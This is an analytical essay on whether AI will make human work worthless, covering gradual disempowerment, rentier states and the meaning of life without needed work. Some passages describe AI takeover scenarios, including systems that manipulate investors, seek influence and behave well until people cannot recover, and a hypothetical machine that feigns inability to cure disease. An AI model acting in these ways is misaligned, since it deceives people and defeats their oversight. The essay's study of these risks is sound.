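We can't tell from steady overall employment whether human work will eventually lose its value. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse only after years, so the early data would look much as they do under business as usual. Wages had not collapsed by mid-2026, which counts against their five-year scenario if the five years began with ChatGPT's release.

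The decline in young workers' employment doesn't show that obsolescence has begun. If the cost of machines capped wages, pay would fall as machines got cheaper, but base pay has hardly changed. Employers may be reluctant to cut starting salaries and hire fewer people instead, which would hide some of the pressure on wages. But occupations less exposed to AI made up for most of the jobs that young workers lost in exposed ones, and young workers' total employment fell by only about 2%. If human work in general were losing its value, jobs in the less exposed occupations would be disappearing too.

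## From economic obsolescence to loss of influence

People whose work has lost its value could still live well on shares, or on a pension that the government pays from taxes on AI companies. But they could rely on this income only while courts enforced shareholders' claims and the government kept paying the pension. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people largely because they depend on people, and may stop once machines can take people's place. This would disempower people, who would lose influence over the economy, the state and their culture even if no AI system seized power.

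Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, military service and consent.
2. AI could do nearly everything that institutions need people for.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less well, and people will find it harder to change them.
4. Losing influence in the economy, the culture or the state makes it harder to keep in the other two.
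5. The combined loss could become impossible to reverse.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have even more influence without trying. For example, customers influence what coffee a café sells because they have money to spend, and most of them earn that money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century.

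Governments depend on people too. A government funded by taxes has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow it. Even a dictator needs human guards. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the work of Charles Tilly, who thought this dependence did much to make states more responsive to their citizens.

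Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear, because their communities lose out to other communities. If AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves, the ideology could do far more damage to people before it died out.

Suppose the town with the AI-run waterworks pays for its services by taxing residents' wages. If the schools become so bad that families leave, the council loses money. If a data centre pays nine-tenths of the town's taxes instead, the council can lose many families before the budget suffers. The council then has less financial reason to repair the schools, but it still has to win elections.

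People can be well looked after without being economically useful. Most children and pensioners earn no wages, yet families and governments spend a great deal on them. But both groups rely on others who have influence. Children have parents who work and vote, while pensioners can vote themselves and are supported by workers who expect to need a pension later.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) criticises the paper at length, and several people defended the paper in the comments. One pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Another comment added that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the people who shape opinion. Dependants can still be cared for after they stop being useful, at least while a large working population supports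 them, but no country has yet consisted almost entirely of dependants.

### Whether owners would keep their power

Competition could push companies to hand over decisions as well as tasks. A company that has people check every investment will lose business to one that lets an AI make faster and better decisions. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect a machine to take over, so human ability can decline before the machine arrives. Sharma and colleagues expect an intermediate stage in which people working alone compete with people working alongside AI assistants. If the people with assistants win because they are more efficient, but they defer to the AI's values, important work could gradually stop serving what people want even while people are still doing it.

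Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than they are today, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy, and most of its growth may go into computing that doesn't benefit them. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might still be nearly free.

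Davidson doubts that either follows from the collapse of wages. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems will probably push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, leaving them little to save. A government could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. People who know nothing about finance could have an AI invest for them.

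In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge disputes the idea that humanity could live indefinitely as a class of wealthy owners. Kulveit and colleagues cite his example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the assets that matter today doesn't guarantee owning the ones that matter after very fast growth. A defender of the paper noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2025. Someone else answered that such rules restrict AIs at least as much as people, and a further reply concluded that the rules would concentrate economic power among the people allowed to invest.

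Ownership may also become a formality. One of the paper's authors gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another participant replied that British kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, and his son James II was deposed. This history suggests that owners would notice a serious threat to their power and fight it, though it also shows that they can lose.

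Davidson objects convincingly that if machines do all the work, their owners can still be very powerful. But this would do little for most people, who own hardly any capital. Davidson himself concludes that the argument points towards a few people holding extreme power rather than humanity as a whole losing it.

A universal basic income would not solve this problem either, because it would give people money within the existing system but not power. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone recalls a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on superhuman intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and people mocked the senator for it. Whittlestone thinks job loss and the threat to humanity's existence may be closer than they look, because people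 with no economic role might lose control of the resources they need to survive.

She suggests asking which jobs people should keep so that humanity retains important kinds of power, for example in politics or infrastructure. This reason doesn't depend on people preferring a human in the role, as they might with priests or chess players. A town might keep human engineers at the waterworks even if nobody cared who ran the pumps, so that the residents could refuse to let somebody else control their water.

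### Who decides what people want

Davidson applies the same reasoning to culture. AIs may produce most films, songs and news, but if people have most of the money, producers will have to make what people want. He also expects people to copy those who are visibly doing well, and to avoid entertainment that leaves its audience miserable.

One of the paper's authors replied that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can shape demand. He observed that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence American right-wing politics on Twitter, and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times wealthier than the people running them. Davidson answered that people would still own the AIs that produce culture. That only partly answers the objection, since people already own the companies that sell clickbait, and those companies compete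 to make it harder to resist.

A small amount of AI-generated culture already persists without anybody planning it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of instructions could get Meta's Llama 3.1 to behave similarly. They say the harm was small. Sydney shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, though people also spread this one because they found it entertaining.

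Spending on persuasion may also have limited effect. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's critique suggested that groups defending human interests might need only 1% of the world's AI-generated content to make something as engaging as the other 99%. People could then choose whichever message they preferred. This is speculative, but it is a reason to doubt that the side with more machines would automatically win an argument.

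### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because they live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Many of them have poorer citizens and less democratic governments than their resources would suggest, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict a similar effect once governments and companies earn most of their money from AI and lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people.

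Their argument also applies to jobs that people would prefer humans to do. Most parents may want a human teacher for their children, but human teachers will keep their jobs only if somebody pays for the school. If educated workers no longer bring in tax revenue, a government has less reason to pay, and parents without wages can't afford to.

Oil states vary too much to settle whether economic obsolescence leads to loss of influence. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists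 Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference partly by fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat built welfare states to calm their people. Drago and Laine doubt that this pressure would work with advanced AI, because a government could detect rebels early and use autonomous drones against them. A ruler who no longer feared revolt could also withdraw existing welfare.

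Norway escaped the curse in another way, by finding oil when it already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per resident. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Countries that are already democratic when AI transforms their economies might therefore do well.

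But Norway still needs its citizens. Oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, and Norwegians staff the hospitals, the army and the ministries. Every oil state relies on people to some degree, and even Equatorial Guinea's rulers need guards. Norway shows that good institutions can keep a large new source of money under public control, but it can't show whether those institutions would survive if the state could also replace its workers, soldiers and officials.

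### Acting before the leverage goes

Voters could try to protect themselves while governments still depend on them. *Position: Token Taxes* argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to do so. Davidson suggests going further by using AI taxes to give everyone capital. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns, so their income wouldn't depend on the government agreeing to a new payment every year.

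Such a law would give people more security than an annual grant, but a government could still repeal it or seize the investments. Kulveit and colleagues call this problem a shifted burden. When people rely on the state to replace lost wages, the state gains economic power over them just as it comes to depend less on their taxes. Asking the state to protect people from harmful AI-generated culture likewise gives officials more control over what people read and hear.

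If a country restricts AI and grows more slowly as a result, its rivals may overtake it economically and militarily. Companies also have a reason to lobby against restrictions and can pay for it with profits from AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to serve mainly as stopgaps, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

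Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would react. They describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but not feedback that slows it down, so in their account people become onlookers to their own decline. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces will often be highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

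Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections may help it absorb the shock, and China's government can control how companies deploy AI, while the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. People might even cause an upheaval before AI becomes extremely powerful, because they expect it to. He calls this a "social singularity".

His critique makes a smooth and uniform slide into powerlessness less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. By his own account, the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. If machines could write scripts that audiences liked as much, the same strike would do the studios very little harm. People therefore have to recognise the danger and agree on a response while withdrawing their work still hurts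 somebody, but the early effects of AI may look like ordinary prosperity.

### Whether the AIs have to be misaligned

The best-known earlier version of the argument, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), assumes misaligned AI. It describes what may happen "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Christiano observes that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing different messages, but it can't learn this way to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her.

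In Christiano's story, AI makes institutions extremely good at reaching measurable targets. Police forces reduce reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints. Investors try to use the profits from their shares to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People correct these failures until the system becomes too complex for them to understand. He calls this "going out with a whimper". In a second part, some AI systems seek influence and behave well only until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation.

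Katja Grace, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in April 2026 that AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same issue. People use their abilities to earn wages, invest, make alliances, persuade others and take part in politics. Agents that are better at all of these and have different goals would gradually take over people's resources and influence, and unemployment is the most visible part of this. Grace accepts that losing only the ability to earn wages would probably not lead to extinction, and that people could be unemployed and safe if AIs cared about them in the right way. One reader replied that even if a single person owned every AI and refused to share, that person and their family would still eat. This is correct if the AIs are obedient, but Grace's argument is about AIs that pursue their own goals.

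The versions differ as follows:

| Version | Why people lose influence | Must the AIs be misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AIs pursue measurable targets, or influence itself, and people can no longer correct them | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people, and competition rewards those that replace them | No, if "aligned" means doing what the developer or operator wants |
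| Drago and Laine | Governments and companies stop gaining from investment in people | No |
| Grace | More capable agents with other goals win at work, investment and politics | Yes |
| Whittlestone | People have little economic role and lose control over resources | Not necessarily, but she assumes people can't keep high-level control of AIs in the economy |

Davidson thinks aligned AI would remove most of the danger that *everyone* becomes disempowered. Presidents and heads of AI companies could ask honest, superhumanly capable AI advisers where their policies were leading. If the advisers predicted that all of these leaders would lose power, the leaders would have a strong reason to cooperate, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that every human losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe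 from misalignment.

The defenders mainly reply by asking whom the AIs would be aligned with. If a government's AIs serve the state as an institution, politicians may end up approving decisions they don't really make. If the AIs serve the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. Leaders also ignore good advice today, and some might accept an arrangement in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI is unconstrained afterwards. If safer AI is also much less capable, competition may stop people from using it even though they know how to build it.

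A loyal AI would partly protect ordinary people, but it could make up for their lack of knowledge more easily than for their lack of bargaining power. A resident of the waterworks town could have her AI read every council document and warn her of decisions that would harm her. She would be better informed than any resident today, but the council could still ignore her if it needed neither her taxes nor her vote.

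Davidson also tried to make the best case for the opposing view. In his scenario, customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop selling honest ones, and people adopt ideologies that justify handing over more and more. He found this coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely on such a scale. His figure of ten is only an impression, since he describes his critique as rough notes from a couple of days' work.

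### Whether the loss would be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment an existential catastrophe because they think it could be permanent. Past governments that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people. If a government can run its economy, courts and army with machines, it could treat people badly for much longer. This is a good reason to expect recovery to become harder, but it does not show that recovery would be impossible.

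*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they have lost it for good. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. People who depend on machines for food might still be able to vote out the government or set up a rival supplier. They would be in much greater danger if the machines also controlled the army and nobody remembered how to grow food without them.

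Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason for optimism, because people could study the problem as it developed and would have AI to help them. In Christiano's story, though, there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, and reformers may not know what to change. Estimates of the danger vary enormously. In 2024, Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a further 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI in a way that led to extinction. Neither his figure nor Davidson's comes from a model that others could test.

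The argument is strongest as a warning about people who own little and would no longer be needed. Their usefulness protects them today, and laws, votes and other people's goodwill might not fully replace that protection. The argument is much weaker as a prediction that all humans will lose influence, including those who own and direct aligned AIs.

Losing influence also differs from losing purpose. A man with no say in how machines run his country may still find purpose in helping his daughter through a divorce. A woman whose AI manages her shares and her votes exactly as she wishes has plenty of influence, but she may find nothing worth doing.

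## Whether a life can have purpose when nothing depends on it

Suppose that AI systems are safe, that everyone gets a fair share of what they produce, and that people can still redirect them or turn them off. Nobody goes hungry and nobody loses influence. According to one argument, people would lose their purpose even then:

1. A person's effort gives her purpose only if it makes a difference to something worthwhile.
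2. Machines can make every such difference at least as well as she can.
3. So nobody's effort gives them purpose.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the argument as stated, because machines don't do everything they could do. A robot that could visit a lonely man makes no difference to him if nobody sends it. For the conclusion to follow, step 2 would have to be that everything worthwhile would actually go just as well if she did nothing, so that she is unneeded for every end at once.

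Step 1 is also ambiguous, because people can be useful without being needed. If purpose only requires being useful, a nurse keeps hers as long as machines leave some of the care to her. If it also requires that her patients would be worse off without her, many nurses would lack purpose even today, since a colleague could cover for them, yet few people think nursing is pointless. A defender of the argument can reply that patients still need nurses as a group, which would stop being true once machines could staff the whole hospital.

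Step 2 is false for goals that consist partly of a person's own effort, such as learning to play a sonata. The argument therefore succeeds only if such goals are too few, or matter too little, to give a life purpose.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" world, where human effort has no practical use. The book consists mostly of fictional lectures and tries out many ideas rather than defending one thesis. Hammerton's (2024) review explains the book's central distinction between shallow and deep redundancy.

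In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom considers this a fairly superficial problem that a society could solve by teaching people to use their leisure well, for example by enjoying art, sport, nature and conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that most earlier utopias were shallow too. They still had scarcity and illness, but their governments shared goods fairly and gave everyone good medical care.

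Deep redundancy also affects leisure. Someone who enjoys shopping for a coat usually wants to end up with a good one too. A machine with more accurate data on her taste and measurements than she has would choose a better one, so going to the shops herself would leave her slightly worse dressed. Exercise would lose its practical use if, as Bostrom imagines, tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept. Studying would be unnecessary if an AI could add new knowledge and skills directly to people's brains.

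The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* reports that Bostrom expects AI to become superhuman even at child care. In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman sets out the reasoning. A robot could be better than a father at teaching his daughter to read, and it would never lose its temper. If he sometimes snaps at her, it would be selfish of him to insist on looking after her himself. Lederman isn't sure that Bostrom is right. Much everyday care meets only small needs, and the value of helping each other might matter more than the better care a robot would give. The girl may also want her father in particular, and no robot can satisfy that wish.

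In each of these examples, people have two reasons for doing something and lose the practical one. If running is no longer needed for health, a woman who likes running loses little, but one who runs only to protect her heart has no reason to go out. However, people often enjoy an activity partly because it is useful, and it is hard to enjoy looking for a coat when a better one is already at home.

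Hammerton expects many readers to think that a problem about such futuristic technology can wait. Bostrom answers that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants. He also thinks extreme cases can reveal what people value, much as a particle accelerator reveals what matter is made of.

### Bostrom's five layers of defence

The Independent describes the "five rings of defence" that Bostrom sets up against futility. Each protects something that the others may not:

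| Layer | What it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | People feel good, perhaps better than anyone does now | They could feel wonderful while staring at a wall |
| Texture of experience | They enjoy things that deserve attention, such as music or physics | They may be only an audience |
| Activity for its own sake | They sing or walk instead of watching others do it | They may have nothing to aim at |
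| Artificial purpose | They have goals, and can fail to reach them | They chose the goals in order to have something to do |
| Social and cultural ties | They have ends that only a particular person can meet | Others have to go on caring who does it |

Pleasure and the texture of experience could make life extremely good. Hammerton mentions enhanced minds that could respond fully to "heartrending beauty". But neither layer answers the three-step argument, because that argument is about effort. Activity for its own sake and artificial purpose do give people something to do. An AI could design challenges that stretch their abilities, or people could set their own, as climbers do on Everest.

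Social and cultural ties, by contrast, make step 2 false. If a man carves a spoon for his sister to show that he is fond of her, a better spoon from a machine wouldn't show that. This defence weakens if people want one another's attention less. Bostrom also supposes that human nature will become fully malleable, so the sister could have her brain altered until any spoon pleased her equally, though it is unclear why she would want to.

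The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. On that view, deep redundancy removes something that the other layers can't replace. Bostrom replies that people could still direct themselves towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating what is good around them, and that they might have better opportunities to do so than they have now. In his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", a meaningful life doesn't require producing anything good.

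If he is right, a life can have meaning without purpose, where purpose means having ends that depend on one's own effort. Someone who spends her days loving her friends and admiring the sea would have a meaningful life even if nothing she did made any difference. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory systematically against its rivals or explain how to weigh pleasure and beauty against lost meaning, so readers can't tell whether they make up for the loss.

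### A life of games

The philosopher John Danaher thinks paid work is bad for most people and welcomes its automation, but he worries about what else machines would take over. Marinescu summarises two of the dangers he describes. In the severance problem, automation cuts the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, which reduces their sense of achievement. In the agency problem, people have fewer opportunities to do something valuable for others.

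Marinescu thinks that Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, escapes both. Hirayama cleans public toilets with great care and takes pride in the work. But if he stayed at home, the toilets would be dirty. He might keep the same attitude if a robot could clean them, but the toilets would then be clean whether he came to work or not.

Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) describes a paradox. Technology powerful enough to free people from bad jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which are among the best things people could do with their freedom. Danaher once hoped that enhancing people would let them keep up with the machines, but he came to think that the enhancements might not arrive in time, or might draw people back into work if they did. So he proposes that people leave such goals largely to machines and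 devote themselves to family, friends and games.

He starts from the definition of a game in *The Grasshopper*, a philosophical dialogue by Bernard Suits. A game has a goal, rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and players who willingly accept those rules. Golfers try to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there, and they accept this restriction because there would be no golf without it. Suits summarized games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He thought people in a perfect technological utopia would do nothing but play them.

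Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. Winning may develop their character or make them happy, but it doesn't make the world better or add to human knowledge. This condition excludes religion, since believers think it is important, and pointless office jobs, since people need the pay. What happens within a game can still matter a great deal, and players can make real friends and learn real skills.

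Danaher's main argument for a life on which nothing depends is about craft. A master furniture-maker loves the work and develops her skills over many years, but commercial pressure may force her to sacrifice quality for speed. Without that pressure, she could do her best work. Danaher draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues make sense only within particular activities. A footballer can be brave as a footballer, even though nothing beyond the match depends on it. In an earlier article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher drew on Thomas Hurka, who thinks achieving something difficult can be good in itself even if the goal is trivial.

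Chess fits this argument better than furniture does, because a chess move is judged by the rules of chess and a table by whether it stays level when people eat at it. If everyone already has a better table, the furniture-maker can still insist that hers be level, but that requirement becomes something like a rule of a game. She still has her skill, though she may miss the family who used to eat at her tables. Danaher accepts that people might compete for status once they no longer compete for money, which could also distort the craft, but he thinks removing the economic pressure would still be an improvement.

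*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* agrees that automation would deprive people of achievements but rejects games as the solution. It argues that a life without paid work loses some sources of meaning but can still get enough meaning from others.

Suits had doubts of his own. His utopia includes a man who wants to do science although computers already hold all the answers, much as someone might solve a crossword without looking at the solution. But at the end of the dialogue, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who discover they have only been playing games and conclude that their lives are hardly worth living.

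### Harder problems instead of none

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "fun theory", a series of essays he published online in 2008 and 2009, offers an alternative to withdrawing into trivial pursuits. He thinks a good future would replace tedious and painful problems with more interesting ones, and that people should keep solving them by their own strength. The problems could get harder as people became more capable.

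He also objects to a future in which superior minds overshadow people. His example is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where machines called Minds run everything and humans live very comfortably without mattering much. He would prefer not to create such companions, at least at first. A superintelligence might instead improve the basic conditions of life and leave people to run their own lives.

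Fun theory therefore makes step 2 false by design. Machines could do everything better, but they hold back from some of it so that people's choices have consequences. This gives people more than a game does, because their successes and failures are real. But a failure is real only if it leaves somebody worse off than the machines would have left them, so it matters a great deal who that is and whether they agreed to it.

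### Discovery, service and grief

Lederman has had fits of dread about automation since the release of ChatGPT. He grew up admiring discoverers such as the polar explorers Amundsen and Scott. Each discovery can be made only once, so if machines make all the remaining ones, people can no longer devote their lives to discovery.

He nevertheless concludes that a discovery matters because of its results, such as the suffering it prevents or the understanding it brings, and not because someone made it first. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse.

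The example shows that being first doesn't matter, but it leaves open whether being replaceable matters, because the alien never cured anybody on Earth. A closer parallel to AI would be an alien ship due to land with a cargo of penicillin on the day Fleming noticed his mould. Fleming would still have found a cure, but the patients would have recovered without him. Some people would admire his life just as much, while others would see the discovery as fine work that turned out not to matter.

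Lederman thinks service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself. He therefore accepts that people would lose something of value if machines met every need. But he denies that they would be worse off overall, since they would gain so much else. Saving a swimmer makes a lifeguard's life go better, but that doesn't give us a reason to want more swimmers to be in danger.

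He compares the loss to the disappearance of the dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. These dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, which people there once depended on for food. It is reasonable to grieve for the dialects, but even the old people don't wish to go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal. Similarly, people might grieve for needed work while rightly preferring a world without it.

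Lederman suggests several things people could do in such a world. They could take up "artificial projects", his name for Suits's games. Some people already fly to Antarctica to ski the last degree of latitude to the South Pole. They could shape their own characters, which he calls the one job no machine can take away. They could also try to understand mathematics or the nature of existence, because understanding is good for a person even if someone else understood it first.

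One reader objected that most people couldn't find meaning in this way. That is partly a question of fact, which evidence from retirement might help answer. The reader also doubted Lederman's comparison with the high jump, which people still enjoy although machines can fly, because spectators want to see a human jump while people who read a novel mostly care about the novel. Lederman replied that people might learn to value the human activity in art as well.

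He doesn't expect to find much comfort in this himself. He sympathises with the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to Google's program in 2016 and later retired because there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Today he understands enough of science and art to feel part of a shared human effort, and he fears losing that feeling if he can no longer follow what the machines are doing. That loss has little to do with being unneeded, since he would feel it even if his help were welcome.

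### Purposes that people can't simply exchange

Many writers tell people who lose their jobs that they can find meaning elsewhere, in sport, politics or family life. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) argues that these writers overlook how people come to find anything meaningful.

Scripter calls meaning "thick" when it comes from identities and projects built up over many years. A lorry driver may have organised his life around driving, and his friends may all be drivers. If self-driving lorries replace him, music is still a good source of meaning in general, but he may have neither the training nor the interest to take it up. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem". The habits that helped him love his work may even make it harder for him to love anything else.

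The loss is worse as long as most people have jobs, because someone without one may feel that he has failed and has no proper place in society. A basic income would replace his wages, but it wouldn't give him a sense of who he is.

Two further terms describe how this could happen on a large scale. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of something that gave a life meaning, and a "meaning wipe" is the disappearance of a whole kind of role or activity. Lorry drivers whose company closes can look for work at another, but if nobody employs drivers any more, they have nowhere to use their skills. AI could cause both kinds of loss at once.

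This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the driver can just take up a hobby. But it doesn't show that purpose is impossible without work, and Scripter doesn't claim that it does. His argument is about the transition, when some people have lost their jobs and others still have theirs. He grants that the connection between work and meaning is contingent, and he leaves open how people would live long after work had disappeared. His theory gives some reason for optimism about that world. If meaning comes from commitments that people build up over time, someone who grew up there could be as committed to her choir or garden as the driver was to driving.

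### The researcher who wants to find the cure herself

A researcher has spent twenty years studying a lung disease that kills 2,000 people a year. A machine could give her a reliable cure by tomorrow, and only she can ask for it. She would rather find the cure herself, which would take about three years. If she doesn't ask, about 6,000 people the machine could have saved will die.

Her search is a game by Suits's definition, or very close to one. She has a goal, she rules out the most efficient way of reaching it, and she accepts this restriction because she wants to do the searching. But her patients have not agreed to the restriction. Danaher's definition excludes her search, because it also requires the goal to be trivial, and finding a cure is not. He also argues that if self-driving cars are much safer, people have no right to insist on driving and endanger others. By the same reasoning,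 the researcher is obliged to ask the machine for the cure.

Lederman would be harsher, since he sees a strange kind of narcissism in "bemoaning the end of others' suffering, disease, and need" because one loses the chance to be a hero. Bostrom's theory leads to the same decision, since someone who truly loves the good would want the patients to recover. Under fun theory, people might be allowed to struggle with problems that machines could solve, but Yudkowsky regards death as a great evil, so he could hardly approve of these deaths.

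The three-step argument has an odd consequence here. If making a difference gives people purpose, the researcher has never had more purpose than in the minute she types her request, because it saves 6,000 people. Yet she may feel that her life's work ended in that minute. So she must want not only to make a difference but also for the result to depend on her skill and effort. Danaher's severance problem describes the loss of that connection well.

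Scripter's account explains why doing the right thing could hurt her so badly. The cello can't replace her twenty years of work on lungs. But her loss doesn't justify the delay, because the patients have also spent many years building their lives, and they would lose all of that.

Suppose, then, that the machine treats everyone tomorrow but agrees not to tell her how the drug works. She can spend the next three years working it out without making anyone wait for treatment. She would keep the search, the use of her skill and the understanding at the end. She would lose only being first to the discovery and the patients' dependence on her. If she still finds the three years worthwhile, she valued the research itself. If she can't bring herself to start, she probably valued being the person the patients needed. There is nothing shameful about that, since anyone who wants to help hopes the help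 will matter, but she could remain that person only if the patients had to wait for her.

### Needs that exist because someone withholds help

The patients need a cure whatever the researcher does, but they need her to find it only because she hasn't asked the machine for it. If she had, they would be well. In that respect she resembles a firefighter who lights a fire in order to put it out. The people in the building do need him, but he deserves no credit for rescuing them, because they would have been safe if he had stayed at home.

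Withholding help is much easier to defend when the person who goes without it has agreed. A pupil may ask her tutor not to give her the answer, and she can change her mind at any time. Skiers on their way to the South Pole have all chosen to face the cold, but their needs on the ice are still real. If one of them breaks a leg, another has to put up his tent.

Suppose a rescue robot follows the skiers just out of sight. If it steps in whenever somebody is in serious danger, the injured man doesn't need his friends to save his life. If they order it to stay away, he does need them, but he may die because of that order. Anyone who wants people to depend on one another in a world of capable machines has to choose between letting the machines prevent serious harm, so that people depend on each other only for less important things, and letting people suffer serious harm that the machines could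 have prevented.

Adults may be entitled to take that risk for themselves. A village could likewise vote to harvest its crops without machines. But if the harvest failed, its children, who had no vote, would go hungry. The village could keep a store of food for them, though the harvest would then matter less.

Secrecy wouldn't avoid the problem. A machine could pretend to be unable to cure a disease so that doctors felt needed. This would give them a sense of purpose, but patients would die as a result, and the doctors would probably be horrified if they found out.

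A whole society could end up in the researcher's position. Scripter is sympathetic to slowing down the development and use of AI, because people adapt better to gradual change. There may be good reasons to go slowly if AI is dangerous, but if it is safe and can cure diseases, slowing it down would make patients wait so that other people could keep their purposes for longer. Slowing it down only in some areas would be easier to justify. An illustrator could keep her job for another ten years without anyone dying, although her customers would pay more for pictures.

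Some needs can only be met by a particular person, so nobody has to withhold a machine's help to keep that person needed. A grandfather may want his grandson to visit, even though a machine would be better company and is available every afternoon. He wants to see the boy, not to make him feel useful, and no machine can meet that need. Needs like this could give people purpose in a world of very capable machines, but they are usually less urgent than the needs the machines would meet. The grandfather would be disappointed if the boy didn't come, whereas the researcher's patients would have died.

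## What happened to people who stopped being needed

No society has yet stopped needing people's work, but many individuals have lost a job, retired, won a large lottery prize or seen a machine surpass them at what they do best. Unemployment harms most groups that researchers have studied, while retirement and lottery prizes mostly don't. People whom machines have surpassed react in very different ways.

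### A town without work

*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes a small textile town near Vienna where the factory had closed and most families had lost their income from work. Their team studied the town in the winter of 1931–32. According to the website Migrant Knowledge (2020), they collected records on 478 families, life histories of 32 men and 30 women, time sheets from 80 people, and notes on what 40 families ate.

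The unemployed had far more free time than before and did less with it. According to the psychologist Oeser's summary of the findings, 88 of 100 men carried no watch, people were late even for meals, and few read books or newspapers. The researchers classed 23% of families as unbroken, 69% as resigned and 8% as broken. In the broken families, the parents were apathetic and no longer looked after their children or kept up appearances. Jahoda and colleagues concluded that long unemployment makes people so apathetic that they stop using even the few opportunities they have left.

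Marienthal doesn't show that people would fare this badly in the leisured utopias that philosophers describe, because its residents had also become very poor. Oeser notes that low income badly damaged their health. A man who stopped reading the newspaper may have lost interest in the world, or he may have been unable to afford the newspaper.

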